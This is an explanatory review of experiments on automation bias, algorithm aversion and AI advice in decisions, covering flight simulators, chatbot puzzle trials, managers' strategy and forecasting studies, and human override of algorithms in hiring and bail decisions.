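Estimates from experiments range from about 7% to 80%, largely because researchers count different things. The highest figure covers people who asked an AI system for an answer, including some who would have made the same mistake without it. The lowest counts only experts who gave up a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. People also often reject correct advice, and in several experiments they did better with an unreliable machine than with none.

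### In the flight simulator

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where designers had put computers in the cockpit partly to reduce human error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared students who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The researchers correctly told all 80 students that their gauges were always right, and warned the half with the computer that it could be wrong.

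*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, describes 100 events spread over eight short flights. When a gauge entered its red zone, for example, the student had ten seconds to press a button. The computer failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the computer made errors of omission, missing an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed only 3% of the same events. Students with the computer also made errors of commission, following its wrong instructions 65% of the time although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

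In the NASA report, students with the computer responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.68. The published abstract says that students without the computer outperformed the others, which is true of the events on which the computer failed but not of all 100 together.

The computer helped a little on many events and did a lot of harm on a few. On the 88 events where it worked, it raised the share of correct responses by about 13 percentage points. On the other 12, it lowered the share by about 52 points. If those effects had stayed the same at other failure rates, the computer would have done more harm than good once it failed on about one event in five. (This is only a rough estimate. Students without the computer got nearly all of the 12 test events right but only 82% of the rest, so the test events were probably easier or the scoring was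 more lenient.)

Professional pilots made similar errors. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough reason to do so. The article also mentions another experiment, in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

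The students thought about 82% of the machine's instructions were correct, when the real figure was 94%, so they underestimated it rather than trusting it too much.

In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed an explanation based more on attention. Checking a machine that is nearly always right takes effort and rarely turns up anything, so people with other work to do turn their attention to that. The students had to use a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target throughout each flight, and every glance at the gauges interrupted this task. Even a person who looks at a gauge may dismiss its reading because the computer disagrees, or see the needle without taking in what it means.

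If inattention is the main cause, telling people to trust machines less should have limited effect. This fits a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

### Puzzles with a faulty chatbot

The cockpit computer gave short instructions, whereas an LLM also gives reasons in fluent prose. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people respond to wrong answers that come with such reasons. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, where a trial was one person's attempt at one puzzle. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand.

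The puzzles came from a test in which a tempting wrong answer tends to come to mind first. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a pump and a hose cost €110 together, the pump costs €100 more than the hose, and the question is how much the hose costs. Many people think of €10, but the answer is €5.

Participants with AI access could consult OpenAI's LLM GPT-4o as often as they liked, and were free to ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. The table shows the share of puzzles that participants solved in the first and third experiments. The two middle columns include people who had the AI but chose not to use it.

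| | AI available and right | AI available but wrong | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 71.0% | 31.5% | 45.8% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 68.5% | 30.7% | 42.4% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 81.0% | 45.5% | 64.2% |

In the first experiment, access to a correct AI raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and access to a wrong one lowered it by 14 (15 in the paper's abstract). Participants consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with AI were also more confident than people without it, rating their certainty at an average of 77 out of 100 compared with 65. Those who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than the rest.

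The 80% figure exaggerates the harm. People chose when to ask the AI, and probably asked more often when they were stuck. Many of them would also have given the AI's wrong answer without asking, since people without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The 14-point fall is a better measure because it compares people who had the AI with people who didn't.

The gain from right answers was also larger than the loss from wrong ones. Because the AI was right about half the time, participants with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for those working alone. A right answer can help only people who would have failed alone, and a wrong one can harm only people who would have succeeded, so the same AI might have done net harm on easier puzzles, where fewer people needed help and more could be misled.

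In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. But it did not noticeably increase how often people followed wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, participants who consulted it followed its answer 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without the limit. Participants under time pressure who used the AI at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right and 12% when it was wrong.

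In the third experiment, some participants earned $0.20 for each correct answer, were entered in a $20 lottery and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% for participants without these incentives. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference.

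Even participants with incentives followed more than half of the wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, the share of puzzles they solved was 19 percentage points lower than without AI, compared with a drop of 12 points in the group without incentives. The drop was larger because incentives had helped people most when they worked alone, so their score without AI was higher to begin with.

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Across the three experiments, when participants consulted an AI that was wrong, they classed 73% of the cases as surrender. People who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender, and those who did better on a reasoning test or enjoyed hard thinking were less likely to. However, the researchers inferred surrender from the answer alone, so a participant who worked through the AI's explanation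 and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered.

These are also short puzzles with planted errors, and nobody lost much by getting one wrong. Almost two-thirds of the participants were online and the rest were in a laboratory. They had no reason to expect an AI that was wrong half the time. A director considering an acquisition has more time, more at stake and colleagues who may object. But the director has no way to check a forecast of how a merger will turn out that is like checking the price of the hose by adding two numbers.

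### Experts, cadets and civil servants

Rates are much lower when researchers count only people who abandon a correct answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. After a two-week break, the experts repeated the task, this time seeing an AI's estimates. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate after seeing the AI's wrong one. Earlier medical studies that Rosbach and colleagues cite found rates between 6% and 11%.

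BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a similar trade-off among 40 clinicians who looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. Since 3.6% of the readings were wrong, the bias lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, while AI raised it by about nine overall.

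Military training may also make people less likely to follow wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Both groups had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a second opinion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues estimated that in the easier rounds, wrong AI advice led the public to switch to the wrong answer 18% of the time and the cadets 8% of the time.

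Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training is a likely reason for the difference but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in the practice rounds. The public got 52%, which is close to chance, and people who are almost guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but that may not fully account for this difference in skill. They also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI became much more familiar in between.

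Neither group changed its answers significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst. The public switched in 12.1% of rounds with AI advice and 11.1% of rounds with human advice. For the cadets, the figures were 6.5% and 6.1%. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice, whether from a person or a machine.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) came to a similar conclusion in the Netherlands, where participants in three experiments were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person they were judging.

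That pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with civil servants. It took place soon after a scandal over childcare benefits in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and this may have made officials more alert to such advice. If people tend to accept advice that fits their prejudices, they will be more likely to miss a machine's errors when those errors match what they already believe. A loan officer might question a surprising refusal but accept one that confirms her view of the applicant's neighbourhood.

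### Rejecting good advice

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people who had seen a forecasting program make mistakes often preferred human forecasts, even when they had also seen it do better than a person. They lost confidence in the program faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often preferred an algorithm's judgement to a human's in structured tasks.

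When people are estimating a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moves them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a manager expects to sell 1,000 pumps next year, an LLM forecasts 1,400, and she settles on 1,120. She has raised her estimate by 120 of the 400 pumps that separated it from the LLM's forecast, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

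According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people move on average about 30% of the way towards the advice they receive, a weight of 0.3. That is usually too little, because moving about halfway tends to be sensible when the adviser is well-intentioned and has formed an independent view. Family doctors who assessed cancer risk with an AI gave its advice a weight of about 0.54.

This helps explain how over-reliance and aversion can both occur. If actual sales are 1,400, the manager gave the LLM too little weight, and if they are 1,000, she gave it too much. Someone who gives every forecast a weight of 0.3 will make both mistakes over a year, even if her attitude to machines never changes. An experiment that uses only wrong advice can detect only over-reliance.

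Kahn and colleagues tried to measure automation bias and aversion in the same people. They report that the public and the cadets rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias in both groups. That figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with a correct first answer, so people who sensibly kept that answer would be counted as rejecting good advice. The 702 members of the public played five easier rounds each, and about 45% of those rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580. The researchers' count covers 1,592 rounds, about the same as the total with AI advice.

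### What makes people rely more or less

People generally rely less on a machine after seeing it make mistakes, but how they encounter those mistakes probably matters. Participants in the aversion experiments had to choose a forecaster, so those who lost confidence in the program gave up its good forecasts as well as its bad ones. Shaw and Nave's participants got feedback on each puzzle and could accept or reject each answer. They rejected more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

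Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. The more accurate machine can still be preferable because fewer errors may remain. Suppose one system is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and its users catch half of the errors, leaving 5. A system that is wrong in only 2 of 100 cases leaves fewer errors, even if its users are so used to its being right that they catch neither.

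The effect of workload is less clear than the attention theory predicts. Under time pressure, the pathology experts relied more on the AI. They did not give up correct estimates more often, but when they did, their new estimates were further from the truth. Time pressure made little difference to whether Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong answers. In other experiments cited by Rosbach and colleagues, it sometimes increased reliance and sometimes reduced it. People in a hurry may follow a machine to save time, or ignore it because they have no time to read its output.

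Experience in the task usually helps, but it doesn't always prevent errors. The more experienced pathology experts relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone, but the pilots who shut down a healthy engine were professionals. The effect of accountability is also uncertain. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect.

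Knowing a little about AI, as distinct from knowing the task, may do more harm than knowing nothing. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran the aircraft experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, and Kahn and colleagues later drew their comparison group from this sample. The people who knew least about AI leaned slightly towards aversion. Those who knew a little were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compared this pattern with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence.

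### When it makes sense to follow 80% of the advice

Suppose a loan officer makes the right decision on 70 of 100 files when she works alone. She now gets advice from a machine, follows it on 80 files that she picks at random, and decides the other 20 herself. Her share of correct decisions is

*fa* + (1 − *f*)*h*

where *f* is the share of files on which she follows the advice, *a* is how often the advice is right and *h* is how often she is right alone. If 90% of the advice is right, she gets 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86 files right.

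| Share of advice that is right | Correct files if she follows none | If she follows 80% | If she follows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 | 86 | 90 |
| 70% | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 50% | 70 | 54 | 50 |

In the "80%" column, she behaves the same way in every row. With good advice, she gains 16 correct decisions, though a critic could call her behaviour algorithm aversion because she would have gained four more by always agreeing. With bad advice, she loses 16, and the critic would call the same behaviour automation bias. Following a machine more often helps when *a* is larger than *h* and hurts when *a* is smaller.

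The loan officer can do better than any figure in the table if she knows which advice to reject. Suppose the machine is right on 90 of 100 files, and by reading the payslips she recognises five of its ten mistakes without rejecting any good advice. She then gets 95 files right while following the machine on 95. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave says that a good AI system "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". To avoid being harmed by wrong advice, the loan officer would have to recognise every mistake on the files she would have decided correctly alone.

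She also needs to know, at least roughly, how often the machine is right on files like the one in front of her. Her employer can partly estimate this from past loans, but a board that asks an LLM about a single acquisition cannot tell which row of the table applies to it.

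## How does AI advice change managers' strategic decisions?

In experiments, AI advice has raised managers' optimism more reliably than it has improved their plans or forecasts. Whether it helped depended on who received it and how they used it. The one trial that measured real revenue and profit found no clear average effect, but weaker businesses did worse with an AI adviser than stronger ones did.

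In the best-known early experiment, from 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business exercises to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Consultants who could use GPT-4 worked better and faster on tasks such as inventing a new product. On a business case chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, 84% of the consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 several times, and later experiments have used tasks closer to strategic decisions.

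### A plan to cut food waste

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked 976 managers to plan a profitable technology start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. They recruited the managers in December 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The managers were 40 years old on average and had four years of management experience.

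All the managers first watched a three-minute video on building a strategy from a theory of cause and effect. Such a theory might be that better forecasts lead restaurants to order less food, which reduces waste and raises profit. Each then wrote a plan of at least 250 words, estimated its chance of success and rated their confidence in it from one to seven.

The researchers then randomly assigned the managers to three groups to revise their plans. The first group worked alone, the second could chat with GPT-4o, and the third used Aristotle, a set of AI agents that the researchers had designed for this approach to strategy. One agent passed each request either to an agent that proposed theories or to one that explained and coached. These agents only answered questions, so the managers still decided what went into their plans. Aristotle also ran on GPT-4o, and both chat windows had the same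 name, so neither the model nor the name can explain a difference between the two AI groups.

Two experts rated the quality of every plan and estimated its chance of success before and after revision, without knowing which group it came from. The table shows how much more each measure rose among managers who used AI than among those who worked alone.

| | GPT-4o | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's estimate of success | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |
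| Manager's confidence (1 to 7) | +0.21 | +0.23 |
| Experts' rating of quality (1 to 5) | +0.26 | −0.03 |
| Experts' estimate of success | +6.2 points | −0.9 points |

The two negative figures are too small to distinguish from zero. Managers with GPT-4o became more confident and wrote somewhat better plans. The experts' estimates rose by more than the managers' own, so their extra optimism looks justified. Managers with Aristotle became at least as confident, but on average their plans did not improve.

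AI advice only slightly increased the managers' optimism, which was already high. Before revising their plans, they gave them an average 63% chance of success, which is optimistic for a start-up that has to halve restaurant waste in five years. Managers who worked alone then raised their estimates by 5 points just by reviewing their own work.

The result for Aristotle may partly reflect how the experts judged the plans. They scored novelty, feasibility, environmental benefit and financial value, and then gave an overall rating. None of these criteria directly measures the soundness of the causal reasoning, which Aristotle was meant to improve, so a real gain might not have shown up in the ratings. The researchers also tested a reduced version with three of its ten agents. The gain from GPT-4o is also uncertain, because an abstract of an earlier version of the paper reported that neither system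 improved quality.

### Experience and education

Among the 184 managers with at least ten years of managerial experience, Aristotle raised the experts' quality ratings by 0.42 points on the five-point scale. GPT-4o raised them by 0.20 points, which could be due to chance. Since Aristotle had no effect on average across all managers, the less experienced ones probably did slightly worse with it than without it.

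The 113 managers with PhDs responded differently. Those who used Aristotle raised their estimates of success by 8.4 points more than those who worked alone, but the experts saw no clear improvement in their plans.

One possible reason, based on the chat records, is that experienced managers more often asked Aristotle to evaluate or refine their ideas, while many PhDs simply asked it to do the task. Of the PhDs who used Aristotle, 64% sent only one message, compared with 34% of those who used GPT-4o. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that the PhDs may have accepted Aristotle's answers because the causal language sounded familiar. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

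The PhDs did much better with GPT-4o. The experts' estimate of the PhDs' plans' success rose by 15.9 points, while the PhDs' own estimate rose by only 4.7. The PhDs therefore gained unearned confidence with only one of the two systems, which counts against a general rule that highly educated people misuse AI.

Experienced managers wrote better plans and became more confident when they used Aristotle. Their confidence rose by 0.39 on the seven-point scale, more than in the sample as a whole, although the published abstract says they improved "without confidence inflation". The PhDs' confidence did not rise on that scale, but they expected more success without a detectable improvement in their plans.

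Even that conclusion is tentative, because the groups were small. The experts' estimate of success for the PhDs with Aristotle rose by 5 points, with a margin of error of about 11, so the data are compatible with no improvement or with one large enough to justify all of the PhDs' optimism. The gain in quality among experienced managers only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), and the researchers compared eight outcomes for two AI systems in each group, so one or two results may have passed the test by luck. Two LLMs that also rated the plans found an improvement among the experienced managers, which lends the result some support.

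### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

Nobody founded the food-waste start-ups, so the experts' opinions are the only evidence of which plans were good. Share price predictions are easier to judge because anyone can later compare them with the actual prices.

In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. According to Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, the participants first saw a chart of recent prices and made a private forecast. Half then consulted ChatGPT and the other half talked to one another, after which everyone could revise their forecast.

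The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked to their peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

ChatGPT may have encouraged the executives to expect the large recent rise in Nvidia's share price to continue. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that LLMs project past trends too far into the future, although the returns on individual shares tend to reverse. Their forecasts were also too optimistic, and their forecast ranges were too narrow.

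Parra-Moyano and colleagues also point to the authority people give detailed answers and to the effects of group discussion. An executive who expects the price to rise by 30% has to defend that figure to colleagues who expect 5% or 10%, and may lower it before anyone offers a better analysis. An executive who asks ChatGPT instead may get several good reasons for a rise without hearing from anyone who disagrees.

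The change in optimism is better evidence than the difference in accuracy. Every forecast was of Nvidia's share price, so if the price had soared, the ChatGPT users might have looked like the better forecasters. The experiment also had no group that simply thought again. In the food-waste experiment, managers who did so became more optimistic without any AI, so ChatGPT may not have caused all of the increase.

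Forecasting next month's share price is also very different from deciding whether to buy a competitor. The pump manufacturer's directors could still be affected in a similar way if each of them asked an LLM about the purchase the evening before the vote. They would arrive with more reasons and more certainty, but possibly all with the same reasons. Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend combining AI with peer discussion, which sounds sensible, but none of their participants did both, so the experiment does not show how well the combination works.

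### The same recommendation, different investments

Managers can also draw different conclusions from identical advice. *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an experiment that Meissner and Keding ran with 140 senior American executives before ChatGPT existed. Each executive considered the same hypothetical investment in a new technology, learned that an AI system had recommended it, and then said how likely they were to invest and how much they would commit.

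Given the same AI advice, some executives invested up to 18% more than others, depending on how they usually made decisions. If one executive put €10 million into a new type of pump, another might have put in €11.8 million.

Meissner and Keding divide the executives into three types. Sceptics want to understand every detail and keep control, so they tend to disregard the AI. Interactors treat its advice as one source among several. Delegators largely leave the decision to the AI, partly to reduce their own risk if the investment fails. Executives who normally put off decisions were happy to hand them to the AI, while those who decided by systematic analysis were reluctant.

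It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the AI advice. All the executives heard that an AI system was in favour, so there was no group with a human adviser or no advice to compare them with. Some people invest more than others whoever advises them. The case also had no right answer, so neither the sceptics nor the delegators can be called wrong.

Meissner and Keding recommend making such decisions in teams. In an interview with CIO Dive, a technology news site, Keding argued that a team includes people with different styles, who may balance out one another's mistakes. The improvement among Nvidia forecasters who talked to their peers is consistent with this. But the study did not test teams, and a team may consist mostly of delegators or have a delegator as chief executive.

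### More arguments, no clear gain in foresight

Managers often ask for AI advice because they are short of time. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, 2026) tested whether the advice helps when time is short. The 348 participants, also from Prolific, had all held jobs with responsibility for business strategy. Participants watched videos about two Kickstarter projects, listed the advantages and drawbacks of each, and chose the one they expected to do better.

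One project, a water bottle with a filter, had raised its money, delivered on time and gone on sale elsewhere. The other, a charging and storage device for power sockets, had done none of these things. Some participants had only three minutes to watch and assess each video, and some could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The table shows how many participants chose the water bottle.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot |
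|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62% | 66% |
| Three minutes per project | 54% | 65% |

Neither gain from the chatbot was statistically significant, but the chatbot may still have made a difference. With only 176 people in the two groups that had a time limit, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 25. The result also comes from a single pair of projects, and it might have been different with another pair.

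The researchers sorted each point in the participants' lists into one of ten categories, such as costs, market size or value to the customer, and counted the categories used for the two projects. Without a time limit, the chatbot raised the average count from 4.1 to 9.4. It also raised the share of points about matters other than the customer, such as competitors and funding, from 17% to 42%. But participants made fewer points within each category when they used it.

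A manager with a longer list may not have thought more widely, since the chatbot may have supplied much of it. Participants who used the chatbot remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves, felt less ownership of their lists and reported more information overload. Among participants given three minutes, those with the chatbot had more to read and rated their time pressure at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for those without it.

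In *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking*, Wu (2025) also found that workshops that used AI to plan for possible futures produced more varied strategic options than traditional ones. The 32 managers in this small study, from three Taiwanese companies, found the AI workshops more efficient. The study does not establish that the additional options were worth pursuing.

These findings may be compatible with the Kickstarter result described earlier, in which the best LLM put 79% of the pairs in the right order, because the two studies used LLMs differently. In the Kickstarter contest, the LLMs made the predictions themselves. Kanis and colleagues instructed their chatbot to list strengths and weaknesses using only the videos, and participants had to work out what these implied. An LLM that judges ventures well may still add little if a manager uses it only to collect arguments.

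### Small businesses in Kenya

Only a trial in a working business can show whether the owner earns more after taking AI advice. In a five-month trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group access to a GPT-4 business assistant. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue and profit.

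The average seems to combine opposite effects. Entrepreneurs whose businesses started out weaker did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those with stronger businesses may have done over 15% better. The evidence for a gap between the two groups is firmer than the evidence for a gain among the stronger businesses, which the researchers describe cautiously.

Weak and strong entrepreneurs differed in which suggestions they put into practice, but apparently not in the questions they asked or the advice they received. Imagine a shopkeeper who buys an item for 40 shillings and sells it for 50. One AI reply might suggest both cutting her price and negotiating with her supplier, and both sound reasonable. If she cuts the price to 45, her profit per item falls from 10 shillings to 5, and she has to sell twice as many to earn the same total. If she instead negotiates the cost down to 38,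 she earns 20% more on the same sales.

This resembles the result for experienced managers in the food-waste experiment, who gained more from Aristotle than the average participant. In both cases, people may have needed good judgement to benefit from the advice. However, the Kenyan researchers grouped entrepreneurs by their earlier results, not their skill. A capable owner may have a weak business because a road closed or a large customer left, and she may then have less money to carry out the better suggestions.

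The trial covers many ordinary decisions by small firms, and most owners can reverse a price cut within a week. Choosing badly among an LLM's suggestions could do more harm in an acquisition, although a board has more people and more time to question them.

### What executives say about themselves

*AI-Augmented Executive Decision-Making* (Sneider, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 500 top executives in which more than half used AI to support strategic decisions. Only 41% of chief executives and finance chiefs said their trust in its output was above average. The survey came from the research institute of Capgemini, a consulting and technology company. Capgemini sells AI services, so it has a commercial interest in showing that its customers' competitors use AI.

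Sneider sees the gap between use and trust as a sign that executives are experimenting faster than they are learning to check the results. But someone can sensibly use a source without trusting it much, as directors do when they read a sales brochure from a company they might buy. "Support" could also mean anything from correcting a slide to choosing which company to acquire. To tell whether AI changed a decision, a researcher would need to know what the executive would have decided without it.

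### Acquisitions with a known outcome

None of the experiments with managers and executives followed a real strategic decision to its outcome. The Kenyan trial measured real results, but from small businesses over a few months. A trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for experiments, is designed to come closer. At least 400 managers from medical technology and biotechnology are to assess a real acquisition that closed on 14 November 2025, using web search alone, web search with GPT-5.4, or web search with Aristotle.

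The managers will say whether they would go ahead with the deal, how much they would pay and how likely they think it is to succeed. The researchers will grade the probability estimates with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A manager who gives the deal a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it succeeds and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails.

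The first plan, from October 2025, relied on experts' ratings of the managers' reasoning. The revised plan adds a comparison with what happens to the acquired business, based on seven objectives set by the board. The objectives run for 36 months, so the results will not be available before the last quarter of 2028, when GPT-5.4 will be long out of date.

Even then, 400 managers will have given their views on a single acquisition. If it goes well, the most optimistic group will probably score best, whether its members reasoned well or were merely hopeful. The Nvidia experiment has the same weakness.

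A more convincing trial would need many acquisitions. Even if AI advice raised the success rate from 50% to 60%, which would be a large improvement, researchers would need nearly 400 acquisitions with the advice and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to persuade the companies to let a random draw decide whether their boards could consult an LLM.

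## Does human review improve the result?

A person working with AI usually makes better decisions than a person working alone. But on average the pair does worse than the better of the two would alone, so a reviewer tends to worsen the results of software that is more accurate than she is. Some reviewers improve on the software, and some ways of organising a review work better than others. However, researchers have tested both mostly on short questions with a right answer, unlike a board's decision about an acquisition.

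### Better than a person, worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. Because the experiments scored very different tasks, the researchers converted every difference into a common unit, Hedges' *g*:

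*g* = (average of the pair − average of the comparison) / standard deviation

Suppose loan officers score 70 points on a test, the software scores 77, and officers using the software score 74, with a standard deviation of 10. Before the correction for small samples, *g* for officers using the software is 0.4 compared with the officers alone and −0.3 compared with the software alone. Many studies report only the first comparison, which makes the pairing look like a success even though the lender would have done better with the software alone.

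The pairs in the 106 experiments did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.64. The table instead compares the pairs with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

| Experiments | *g* compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI alone | +0.46 |
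| AI better than person alone | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, because it comes from only 34 results, but the difference between creative tasks and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that creative work includes routine parts, such as filling in the standard sections of a document, that people can leave to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then chose between their answers.

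People seem to choose well between their own judgement and an AI's only when they are good at the task themselves. In one set of experiments, people working alone identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the same researchers asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, the people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People who struggle to recognise fake reviews also struggle to recognise the AI's mistakes.

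The comparison is somewhat biased against the pairs. When people and AI are about equally good, chance puts one of them ahead in any given experiment, and the pair is then compared with that higher score. This can't explain the result for hotel reviews, where the AI was 18 points ahead of the people. The averages also combine experiments with very different results, and they cover the tasks that researchers chose to study, which may not resemble ordinary office work.

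Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the most unusual ones. Better AI has therefore not removed the problem. In the Kickstarter contest, too, averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a worse result than using Gemini's alone.

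AI agents found the papers for the newer analysis and extracted the figures. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI system rechecked the figures from 30 papers without finding a mistake. That is reassuring, but finding none in 30 papers is still compatible with mistakes in up to a tenth of all the papers.

### When people overrule a machine at work

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies filling the same kind of low-skilled job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The companies introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could still hire anyone they liked.

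The test predicted how long workers would stay. On average, workers rated green stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. This mattered to the companies because half of all workers left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

Hoffman and his co-authors counted an exception whenever a manager hired, say, a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have found better workers. Instead, their hires left sooner, even when the researchers compared managers who had similar applicants to choose from. Data from the companies that measured output per hour showed no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for faster workers.

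The data did not include job offers, so a manager would wrongly appear to have overruled the test if all her green applicants had turned her down. No one assigned discretion at random, either. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that managers mostly overrule a test for good reasons.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found large differences between individual reviewers. They studied bail judges in a large American city, who decide whether a defendant stays in jail before trial. An algorithm estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or face a new arrest and recommends release or detention, but the judge may overrule it.

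Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of the 80 then miss a court date or get arrested. The researchers asked how many would have done so if the court had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. Comparing the two at the same release rate keeps a judge from looking inaccurate merely because she is stricter or more lenient than the algorithm's designers.

Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released, just as a lender never sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The researchers estimated these missing outcomes from the records of lenient judges. Because the court assigned cases almost at random, lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants, and the lenient judges released some of the kind whom strict judges would have detained.

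On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% would have done better to pick their overrides at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm.

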